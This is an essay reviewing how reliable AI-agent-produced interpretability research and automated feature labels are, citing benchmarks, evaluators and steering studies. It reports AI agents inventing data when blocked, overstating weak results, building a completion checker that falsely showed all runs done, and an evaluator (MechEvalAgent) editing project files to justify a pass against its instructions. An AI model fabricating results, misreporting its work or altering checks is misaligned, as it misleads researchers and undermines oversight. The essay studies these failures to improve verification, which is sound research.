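A mistake does more damage when readers can't detect it from the report. Anyone who read only GLM-5.2's conclusion about its clinical-symptoms feature would have had no reason to look at the activation it called negligible.

Goodfire described three habits of this sort in 2025, after several months of using agents for its own research. Agents sometimes invented data when something blocked them from getting a result. One couldn't download a dataset, so it decided to draw a figure showing the trend it expected. Agents also presented weak results as positive, for example by calling an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. If half the examples in a test are positive, answering "yes" every time scores 0.67, so 0.5 could easily mean that the agent had found nothing. Finally,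 agents mistook bugs for discoveries, accepting 100 percent accuracy as a real result when a coding error had produced it.

Goodfire didn't count how often any of this happened. It expected many of the problems to go away as models became more capable.

### How common the problem still is

That expectation looks partly right. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. An AI judge compared each of the 135 resulting papers with its code and logs, and found that 68 claimed work the agent had never done and 85 contained numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. But newer models did far better. Claude Opus 5 claimed work it hadn't done in 11 of its 15 papers, Opus 5.5 in two, and GPT-6 Astra in one.

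GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have helped it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a different model judge 30 of the papers. That model passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra did, so the exact failure counts depend a lot on the judge.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 individual numbers by hand. About four in five of those without proper support appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. These misplaced numbers are harder to catch than invented ones, because a program that only searches the files for each reported number would accept 87 to 95 percent of them.

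Agents still invent data under pressure, though. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes SciIntegrity-Bench, a test in which the only correct response is to admit failure. Seven models failed the test in 34.2 percent of runs. When data were missing, all seven made up synthetic data and differed only in whether they disclosed it. Without explicit pressure to finish, they still made up data but were much more likely to disclose it. The test is designed to provoke misconduct, so 34.2 percent isn't an estimate for ordinary research.

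*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* provides some contrary evidence. People reviewed the model calls and all the committed code behind two agent-written papers and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented anything. Seven of 11 people surveyed had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. Instead, the agents started with marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results, though some collaborators thought the agents settled on those results too early. Two papers are too few to show how often agents misrepresent their work.

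### Critic agents

Goodfire's remedy was to have another agent criticize the work. It tried three kinds of critic: one that reviews a finished experiment, one that watches a session and intervenes when it spots a shortcut, and one that a researcher can chat with about a session in progress. The chat version can use another company's model. In one case, GPT-5 read the transcripts of a Claude Sonnet 4 session and found an error in the experiment's code. Goodfire published no figures on how many errors its critics catch or how many false alarms they raise.

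A separate critic makes sense because agents check their own work leniently. Lee and colleagues read 64 of their agents' runs and found this in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The model then built a completion checker from the script's list, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started.

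But a critic that reads only the paper isn't much help. The survey *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a study in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82 percent of deliberately fabricated papers. In another study it covers, auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7 percent of the time on a balanced set of cases, barely better than chance. When they also had the files from the research process, they were right 81.5 percent of the time. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, reports that AI reviewers inflate the scores of AI-written papers and penalize statements that flag risks, which apparently gives authors a reason to leave out limitations.

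### MechEvalAgent

MechEvalAgent, the evaluator that Bai and colleagues built for interpretability, gets the code and data as well as the paper. It consists of several agents running on Claude Code, each with part of a yes-or-no checklist. They check three things:

- **Coherence:** whether the code follows the plan, the conclusions match the results, the effects are large enough to matter, and the report includes some measure of uncertainty. For AI-generated projects, they also check whether the agent did what its instructions asked.
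- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs and computes what it should, and whether a fresh session of the same model can get the same results from the plan and code without seeing the report. Numbers have to match within 5 percent.
- **Generalizability:** whether the finding holds on a new model or new data. This check is quite easy to pass, since the agent gets up to three tries to find a suitable model or dataset and needs only one example that works.

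Bai and colleagues ran it on 30 projects. Agents had produced 20 of them: ten replications of known results, including the Mary and John circuit, and ten investigations of open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories that human researchers had written for their papers.

Over 90 percent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 percent failed at least one coherence check. These figures overstate the problems. A block of code that crashed counted as a failure even if the agent fixed the error in the next block, and so did repeated code. Missing statistics account for almost all of the coherence figure, since 24 of the 30 projects (80 percent) lacked adequate error bars or significance tests. Seven departed from their plan, seven didn't justify important choices, and two relied on negligible effects. The average failure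 rate implies that only one project drew a conclusion that contradicted its own recorded results.

That one was evidently the Mary and John replication. The agent wrote that its experiments "strongly" supported its circuit, but the circuit alone retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favored the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on its memory of the published result. In another replication, an agent studying acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full dataset. The agent's figure was therefore too low, but readers still couldn't have known that it covered only 20 examples.

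Three human experts reviewed the projects with the same checklist and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and raised 51 more. Its verdicts matched the experts' more than 80 percent of the time.

MechEvalAgent's rate of agreement with the experts is much weaker evidence that it works than its finding 67 of the 87 problems. The checklist has about 20 items, so 30 projects give roughly 600 verdicts. If each problem is one failed item, an evaluator that marked every item as passed would have agreed with the experts about 85 percent of the time and found none of the problems.

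Some of the 51 extra problems were important. In a study of how models handle unanswerable questions, removing the agent's circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components, which weakens the claim that the circuit matters. The human expert had noted only that the justification was insufficient. But others were probably trivial. The experts and MechEvalAgent disagreed about repeated code in about 20 of the 30 projects, usually because MechEvalAgent flagged copied blocks that the experts didn't mind.

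In one of the 20 problems that only humans found, an agent studying multilingual instructions reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as the average over the whole task, when it came from translation alone. This should worry anyone planning to rely on automated review, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues found misplaced numbers of this kind to be common.

When Bai and colleagues stopped the evaluator from running code, or gave it only the final report, agreement fell to about 45 percent on average, and the evaluator failed too many projects in both cases. AI reviewers that can't run anything seem able to be either too strict or too lenient, depending on how the researchers set them up.

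The study's three experts were authors of the paper, and only one of them reviewed each project, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed. The same three rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's comments above 4.7 out of 5. Under the study's strict pass rule, an item passed only if MechEvalAgent passed it in all three runs. If each run had a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing an item, this rule would wrongly fail it about 14 percent of the time. With a majority vote, agreement rose to 89.4 percent.

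### Agents' work compared with people's

On the same checklist, the human repositories passed 78.9 percent of items, the agents' replications 75.0 percent, and the agents' answers to open questions 75.7 percent. The gap is small, and the comparison isn't quite fair to either side. The human projects came with finished papers, while nobody had filtered the agents' output. But Bai and colleagues told the agents how to structure their output, and the human researchers had never seen that format.

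The human and agent projects differed most in their statistics. Six of the ten human projects reported uncertainty properly, and none of the 20 agent projects did. But every generalizability failure was in a human repository, partly because the code often worked only with particular models. One human repository also had no code for two sets of experiments described in the paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open.

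Human research in this area isn't a high bar. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies that used language models, in which none of the studies with runnable code reproduced fully. Many human papers would also fail a standard for AI findings, but I don't see that as a good reason to lower it.

### A standard for accepting a finding

No single proposal covers everything, but MechEvalAgent's checklist, the rules of the other benchmarks and the conferences' policies together suggest eight requirements.

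| Requirement | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A plan frozen before the results | Switching to whichever measure came out well | A bad measure chosen in advance |
| Runnable code behind every reported number | Experiments that never took place | Code that runs but computes the wrong thing |
| An independent rerun | Results that depend on undisclosed choices | A flaw in the plan that both runs follow |
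| A causal test | A feature that responds to a concept but doesn't affect the output | An effect that a broader concept explains equally well |
| Held-out inputs | A label that fits only the agent's own examples | A near miss that is absent from both sets |
| A baseline | A score that a random network or a trivial rule would match | A wrong explanation that still beats the baseline |
| A record of failed attempts | The best of many tries presented as the only one | A failure that the agent took for a success |
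| A named human who answers for the claim | Claims that nobody has checked | Mistakes that this person can't recognize |

A frozen plan is useful only if the agent can't edit it afterwards. In early tests, MechEvalAgent itself sometimes changed a project's source files to justify a pass, against its instructions, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. Agents also keep poor records. Lee and colleagues required files such as a timestamped plan and a record of attempted work, but 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records.

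Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that checks the link between numbers and code without using an AI model. It looks for the specific result that a sentence describes. People judged 78 of the 85 numbers it certified to be correctly sourced. But it certified only 23 percent of the numbers tested, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a person should check an uncertified number rather than assume it is false. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that agents record the link between each claim and its evidence, including any evidence against the claim, which would make numbers easier to check.

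The rerun should ideally use a different model, because two sessions of the same model can share a misconception or recall the same paper. MechEvalAgent uses the same model in a new session. It checks its reruns for outside information, but the kind of memorization that Haklay and colleagues found in Claude can be hard to spot.

The Portuguese task shows the value of held-out inputs and causal tests. Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna each chose a feature after testing it on its own sentences. When Tan and colleagues tried the features on new texts, none activated on a Portuguese passage about rain, but they did activate on an English warranty statement. Steering with them produced no Portuguese on any of six prompts. Either test alone would have ruled out all three features.

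Failed attempts matter because agents can make many of them. If an agent tries 20 useless methods, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of looking successful by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a study in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and barely mentioned this selection or didn't mention it at all. Without the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

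How many of the eight standards a finding should meet depends on how it will be used. Someone looking for an idea for the next experiment can skip most of them, but anyone using a feature as evidence that a model is safe to release needs all eight. The causal test, held-out inputs and baseline matter most in that case, because an agent's honest report can meet the other five and still reach a wrong conclusion.

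### What conferences and archives require

Existing rules mostly concern the last requirement, the named human. NeurIPS (2026), a major machine learning conference, doesn't allow agents as authors and holds the human authors responsible for everything in the paper. ICLR, another major conference, requires a human author even if a language model produced all of the research.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* also requires a section on AI use. Authors must disclose whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, implemented methods or interpreted results, which covers most of what an interpretability agent does. If a model introduces a substantial falsehood, ICLR treats it as an ethics violation by the authors and can reject the paper without review. NeurIPS asks authors to describe AI use in their method only if that use is important, original or non-standard.

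Neither conference's AI policy calls for a frozen plan or an independent rerun. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it, and reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material. It accepts papers whose main contribution is a negative result, which gives authors some reason to report failures. NeurIPS has a stricter rule on writing for its separate position paper track, where papers must be substantially human-written.

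The preprint server arXiv now suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), the rule requires incontrovertible evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale. It also catches only authors who didn't read their own paper, so the Mary and John report, with its −4.2 percent circuit, would presumably have been accepted.

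In a statement about mathematics quoted by GMX, OpenAI wrote that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced, and that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would be a misrepresentation. Such attribution tells readers who did the work, but not whether the result is correct. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof, but not a claim about a circuit.

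Interpretability researchers have started developing their own standards. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for shared guidelines developed through continuous collaborative reviewing, and argue that the field must be auditable before people can use it for AI safety or governance. BlackboxNLP, a long-running interpretability workshop, added a special track on reproducibility and reliability in its 2026 *Call for Papers*, with a reproducibility challenge. Participation is voluntary, so for now an agent's finding is independently rerun only if someone chooses to do it.

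## How label errors reach published claims

Researchers who use a feature label in a paper have usually looked it up in a public catalog such as Neuronpedia, which holds AI-written labels for huge numbers of features. A search for "deception" returns a list of candidate features, including any that the AI mislabeled as related to deception.

### From a catalog entry to a sentence

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) took most of the steps that lead from a feature label to a published claim. They wanted to know whether a model that claims to be conscious is just playing a role. At the time, Goodfire offered a public interface to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with labeled features that anyone could steer. Berg and colleagues chose features related to deception and roleplay, and their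 paper shows results for six, including one labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods".

The researchers told the model to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96 percent of trials when they suppressed several of the features together, and in 16 percent when they amplified them. They wrote that, taken at face value, the result suggests models may be playing a role when they deny having experiences, rather than when they claim to have them. The researchers don't claim that the models are conscious.

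The experiment measured how certain directions affect Llama's answer to a question. The link between those directions and deception came from the labels. Without the labels, the experiment shows only that suppressing some directions makes Llama say yes more often, which is odd but isn't evidence about honesty.

To look for other evidence, Berg and colleagues steered the same features while the model answered 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. This gap could mean that suppressing the features makes the model more honest, or that amplifying them makes its answers worse. A model can also repeat a misconception without deceiving anyone, so a low score is not necessarily evidence of deception.

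Later papers tend to repeat the label along with the result. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on whether to trust models' self-reports, calls the features simply "the deception features" when it summarizes the experiment.

| Step | What a person normally checks | What usually gets no check |
|---|---|---|
| An explainer writes a label and a catalog stores it | Nothing, for most features | Whether the label is right |
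| A researcher searches the catalog and picks features | That the label fits the topic, and perhaps some excerpts | Text outside those excerpts |
| The researcher groups features in a circuit diagram | That the groups make sense | Whether features with similar labels do the same job |
| The researcher steers a feature | That the output changes | Whether unrelated features would change it as much |
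| The researcher writes what the model "thinks" | Coauthors and reviewers compare the sentence with the results | The labels |
| Other papers repeat the sentence | That they cite it accurately | All of the above |

Another problem arises in the circuit step, where researchers often decide which features belong in a diagram by removing each one and keeping those whose removal does the most damage. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several dictionaries on the same model with different random starting points. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another dictionary, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

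Researchers traced the differences between retrained dictionaries to a single direction that accounts for nearly all the variation in the model's activity. Each dictionary rebuilds that direction from a different handful of features, so a diagram made from such features could have accurate labels and still show different parts if someone retrained the dictionary. The problem depends on the model. In two Gemma models, 87 and 92 percent of the top 50 features did recur.

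### The arithmetic of six labels

Suppose a claim depends on six labels, each with a 90 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. This figure applies to a circuit in which each component passes something to the next, because one wrong label makes the explanation wrong.

Label errors probably aren't independent, since one explainer usually writes all the labels from the same kind of evidence. It might mistake stories about liars for lying every time. Say there is a 5 percent chance of a mistake that ruins all six labels, and the rest of each label's 10 percent error risk is independent. The chance that all six are right is then

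0.95 × (0.90 / 0.95)⁶ ≈ 0.69.

Shared errors help here because they are concentrated in fewer cases. But they increase the risk of error for a claim that has more evidence than it needs, such as one that would still hold if only four of the six labels were right.

| Chance that enough labels are right | Errors independent | 5 percent chance of a shared mistake | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
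| The claim needs all six | 53% | 69% | 90% |
| Any four are enough | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| Any one is enough | 99.9999% | 95% | 90% |

Berg and colleagues' claim is closer to the lower rows, since all six features showed the same pattern. But if the explainer misread all six in the same way, they provide little more evidence than one feature would. Using several explainers may not solve this. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected labels from three models by different companies in *DECODE*, and warn that even agreement among them may reflect shared biases.

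Labels found by searching are also likely to be less accurate than the average label. In a catalog of 65,000 features, for example, 50 might concern deception. If the explainer labels 45 of those correctly and wrongly gives a deception label to one in every 1,000 of the rest, a search for "deception" returns 45 right features and about 65 wrong ones.

### Right about the input, wrong about the output

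An accurate label can still mislead, because it usually describes the text that activates a feature, while the claim is about what the feature makes the model do. Another of Berg and colleagues' six labels is "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". Such instructions would appear in a prompt, and a feature could activate on them without making the model conceal anything.

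Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, show how the two can come apart by examining a feature's weights. Each feature has one set of encoder weights, *e*, which determines what it responds to, and a separate direction, *d*, which it adds to the model's activity. The model also has a list of numbers for every token it can read (the embedding) and another for every token it can write (the unembedding). For any token *t*, this gives two scores:

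input score = *e* · embedding(*t*)

output score = *d* · unembedding(*t*), after rescaling *d* as the model would.

A feature's encoder vector *e* indicates which tokens should activate the feature, and its decoder vector *d* indicates which tokens the feature makes more likely. An explainer that reads activating text gets information about *e*, but steering adds *d* to the model's activations.

In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the early layers match a coherent group of input tokens, and almost none match a coherent group of output tokens. By the last layer, more than half match output tokens and practically none match input tokens. Liu and Deng tested the output scores by removing features while the model ran. Removing a feature typically changed the model's score for that feature's top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar features with no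 clear output tokens.

Other features mainly affect which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to. Removing one of these features typically changed the relevant attention pattern at least nine times as much as removing a comparable feature, and often far more. An explainer would still label such a feature by whatever its excerpts have in common, but the label wouldn't mention attention.

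*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives two examples from Gemma 2. One feature activates on the word "primary". Steering strongly with it made the model write "school school school", as if it had just read "primary". Another feature makes the model write about hair, but none of its strongest activating tokens are hair words, so a label based on those tokens would probably miss its effect.

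Better label scores don't reliably identify dictionaries that are good for steering either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 dictionaries and ranked them by label score and by how well they steer. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair of these dictionaries, the one with the better label score also steers better about 65 percent of the time. The association disappeared when they selected the features with the largest effects on the model's next word.

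### Documented cases

Few documented cases show a label or automated score misleading published work, and the ones that exist are rather messy.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a month before Berg and colleagues' paper, is the closest to a direct test of the deception labels. The researchers had models play a game in which a player with a secret role does better by lying about it. They steered more than 100 of Goodfire's deception-related features for the same Llama model, and the model kept lying. One of those features was labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", like one of Berg and colleagues' six, and pushing it to either extreme made no difference. Steering a feature labeled as bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool itself worked.

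DeLeeuw and colleagues also examined features in a Gemma model, where those labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. They call their results preliminary, and they ran only 2 to 30 games per model. The features might affect how Llama talks about itself without controlling whether it lies in a game. Still, if turning a "deception" feature all the way down doesn't stop a model from lying, the feature's label is poor evidence that another answer was honest.

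In a second case, several papers had identified "reasoning features" by finding features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected features the same way, then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each one, such as "wait", into ordinary web text. Depending on the model and dataset, 45 to 90 percent of the features became more active, counting small increases. In the main experiments, 23 to 66 percent showed large increases.

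For 248 of the features that passed this test, Gemini 3 Pro looked for counterexamples. It wrote texts that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature no longer activated. Gemini judged that none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature. That count may be too low, because the standard was strict and the same model both searched for the counterexamples and gave the verdict.

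Steering might not have exposed the mistake. If a feature really detects the word "wait", amplifying it can make the model write "wait" more often, and the resulting answer is longer and more hesitant, which looks like more reasoning. When Ma and colleagues steered three of the features on difficult math and science questions, accuracy never improved and usually fell.

In the third case, the choice of features made a method look worse than it was. AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, concluded that even simple methods beat SAEs. It used dictionaries that already had labels on Neuronpedia. Arad and colleagues instead amplified each feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), checked whether the words it was supposed to promote became likely, and dropped the features that failed.

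| Steering score on Gemma 2 9B (maximum 2) | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without the output check | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features that passed the strictest output check | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to AxBench's figures. Compared with their own rerun, the check raised the scores by 86 and 21 percent. The filtered average also leaves out the features that failed. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also got close to LoRA after replacing the AI-written labels with tags that people had given to posts on the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, which probably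 helped. AxBench correctly found that prompting works best, but its low score for SAEs was partly due to which features it used.

In none of these cases did anyone trace a false claim to a particular wrong label. Such errors may be rare, but hardly anyone checks for them. Checking requires new experiments on features from another group's paper, and those features may no longer be easy to get. Goodfire said in a February 2026 update to its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that it had deprecated the interface used in both deception studies. DeLeeuw and colleagues had also downloaded a dictionary for Llama 70B, but that copy came without labels.

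Bad labels are certainly common enough to cause more cases. Kim and colleagues tested a rule that accepts labels on their scores alone, and it accepted labels for 58 percent of the features that a reviewer had judged to be noise, meaning they had no coherent pattern to describe. The reviewer was one of the paper's authors, working with an AI model's suggestions. The 233 features reviewed were harder than average, so the share might be lower elsewhere.

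### Catching the errors earlier

Nobody can recheck a whole catalog by hand, but a paper usually depends on only a few labels. The three experts in Kim and colleagues' study spent about a minute on each judgment, so a first look at six labels would take less than ten minutes. One quick look isn't enough, because each expert's verdicts agreed only moderately with the reviewer's, and combining all three experts' verdicts gave better results than using any one expert's.

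Reading the excerpts before the label also helps. One expert who read the AI explanations first later had to reverse three verdicts. Kim and colleagues didn't see this problem in the two experts who started with the excerpts.

Catalogs could show how uncertain a label is. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats earlier advice to treat automated labels only as hypotheses, but a catalog that prints one label and one score doesn't encourage readers to do so. Displaying several explainers' labels side by side would probably help more than adding scores. In Kim and colleagues' study, all three experts relied on agreement between the explanations, and two largely ignored the scores.

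Researchers should also record the exact model, layer, dictionary and feature number, the wording of the label, and which explainer wrote it and when. They should save the excerpts too, so that another group can recheck the claim even if the catalog changes its labels or shuts down.

Causal tests need a comparison with other features. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) chooses features without using their labels, keeping those that make a model switch between revealing and hiding a secret key. A feature might do this on one prompt by chance, so the study compares the ten most common features with 100 random groups of ten. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) uses random interventions to test claims that certain features control whether a model leaks personal data. It uses random interventions that leave the text about as coherent as the feature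 interventions do, because a model that produces incoherent text also won't leak personal data.

Labels can also describe both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output, as the agent's labels do in *From Input to Output* (2026). On 500 concepts from AxBench, using these labels to choose features for steering improved results by 23 percent over no filter and by 30.5 percent over Arad and colleagues' output check, which implies that the output check did slightly worse than no filter. This test used Gemma 2 2B, so the output check apparently didn't help on that model, although it had helped on a larger model in the same family.

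## Is the method being automated sound?

A more accurate label helps only if the thing it labels is a real part of how the network works. Since 2023, much of the field has labeled SAE features because neurons looked too jumbled to be worth labeling. But in October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic published evidence that neurons are much less jumbled than most people thought, and other work showed that the features an SAE finds depend heavily on how it was trained. AI systems may therefore have written millions of labels for features that aren't real parts of how networks work.

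### Why researchers moved to features

Some neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts, and researchers call them polysemantic. The most famous one, in an early image model, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. An Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, its usual explanation. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to give them overlapping directions, which it keeps nearly at right angles to limit interference.

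A toy network with two neurons and three concepts shows the idea. The directions can point 120 degrees apart:

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The numbers in each pair are the activations of neuron 1 and neuron 2, in that order. Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so nobody could give it a sensible short label. The network can still detect concept 1 by measuring activity along *d*₁, which gives 1 when only concept 1 is present and −0.5 when only one of the others is. Concepts interfere with each other when they appear together. If concepts 2 and 3 are both present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many more directions with much less interference.

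If networks work this way, it makes sense to find the directions before labeling anything. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a small one-layer language model. The model's neurons were much harder to interpret. The median neuron scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Most of OpenAI's neuron labels, published the same year, also scored badly.

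*Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford blog post, explains that SAEs are built on the assumption of superposition, that networks store at least some of their features as overlapping directions. Training produces a dictionary whether or not that's true, so an SAE doesn't test the assumption. Heap and colleagues got labels that scored well even when the networks' weights were random.

### The evidence against features

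SAEs disappointed Google DeepMind when researchers already had a concept in mind and wanted to detect or manipulate it. Much simpler tools did better at this. But Nanda says SAEs were pretty good when researchers didn't know why a model was doing something and wanted ideas they might not have thought of.

One of those tools is the linear probe, which detects a concept by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's activity, with weights fitted to labeled examples. Another is a steering vector computed from two contrasting prompts, like the one Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither tool needs a dictionary. People often use automated labels to search a catalog for a concept they already have in mind, such as "deception", and this is a case where the simpler tools did better.

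SAEs also leave out a lot. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that when researchers replace a model's activity at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of it, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit can require SAEs at several layers, which may do more damage. Nanda replied that it is hard to convert the drop in performance into computing power accurately, and that nobody really knew how to evaluate an SAE. He guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

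The more basic problem is that another training run can produce different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on varying amounts of a model's activity and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They paired the features one to one and counted the close matches. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of features matched closely after training on 5 million tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million.

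However, the reconstructions were already close to the reference's after 5 million tokens. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the model's activations about equally well using mostly different features.

Label scores do little to reveal this. More training data sometimes raised and sometimes lowered them. When Ghosh and colleagues trained on deliberately varied activity instead of a random sample, label scores improved in 79 percent of comparisons, but reconstructions tended to get worse. An agent told to find the dictionary with the best labels could easily choose one that represents the model less faithfully.

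### What defenders of features say

Some of this disagreement may come from too little training, since the share of matching features was still rising, but more data can't fix all of it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on a sample and on the full data eventually converge if, among other conditions, there is only one best dictionary. If several are equally good, no amount of data will determine which one is learned. They also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features.

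Ghosh and colleagues attribute a better defense to Lan and to Gerasimov and their coauthors. Even when individual features differ between dictionaries, the spaces they cover are similar, and the unstable features cluster in small regions that recur across dictionaries. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field with different numbers if one records positions as distances north and east and the other as distances northeast and northwest.

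This supports the dictionary as a whole more than the labels. "Northeast" is an accurate label for one of the second surveyor's axes, but the first surveyor has no such axis. If the choice of axes is arbitrary, a claim about what one feature does is partly a claim about how somebody trained the SAE.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features carry little information about the model's activity or predictions, so perhaps the features that matter are stable. The evidence from Delisle and Tan's retrained dictionaries is mixed. Most of the 50 most important features recurred in two Gemma models, but hardly any did in GPT-2.

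### Cammarata's case for neurons

Nick Cammarata started OpenAI's 2023 neuron-labeling project, which found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, estimates in an informal October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary. The 2023 and 2026 figures come from different models and different standards, so they don't measure progress on one scale.

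A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many modern models, a neuron can be strongly active in either direction. It has a fixed output direction *w*, and when its activation is *a*, it adds

*a* × *w*

to the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. An activation of 4 pushes that list along *w*, and −4 pushes it equally far the opposite way. Since the effects are opposite, it's reasonable to ask separately what each sign is for.

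However, counting poles makes the result look cleaner. A neuron that is positive on tax law and negative on birdsong counts as two poles with one job each, even though the neuron has two unrelated jobs. Even if the estimate is exactly right, a great many neurons could still need two labels.

The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before people ignore it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone who looks only at its strongest activations will call it a Titanic neuron, while someone who includes the weak ones could call it a neuron for sea travel, or say it has two or three jobs. The figure also depends on whether an idiom and a close relative in another language count as one thing or two. When Cammarata examined smaller sets more closely and considered only strong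 activations, about 97 percent weren't arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall number mainly because early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

He puts more weight on why different inputs activate the same neuron. He thinks most neurons that seem to respond to a jumble of inputs come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding during training to new inputs related to earlier ones. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might well think its inputs were unrelated.

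Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers first saw much of this. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it with improvements that later networks use, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 percent of those neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, smaller networks should combine more unrelated concepts because they have less room. Instead, the smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

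Other evidence from image models, however, suggests that neurons are not the best unit for explaining a network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet with principal components, which are the directions along which a network's activity varies most. Explanations based on the components were more complete and easier for people to understand. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reply that AlexNet's design made its neurons messy. That would explain both results, but it would also mean that whether neurons are a good unit may depend on the network.

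### What Goodfire's tests prove

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study of another open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents experiment on neurons and write a label for each, then gave the labels to a judge. They conclude that most neurons have only one role or one that matters far more than the rest, but that some are polysemantic.

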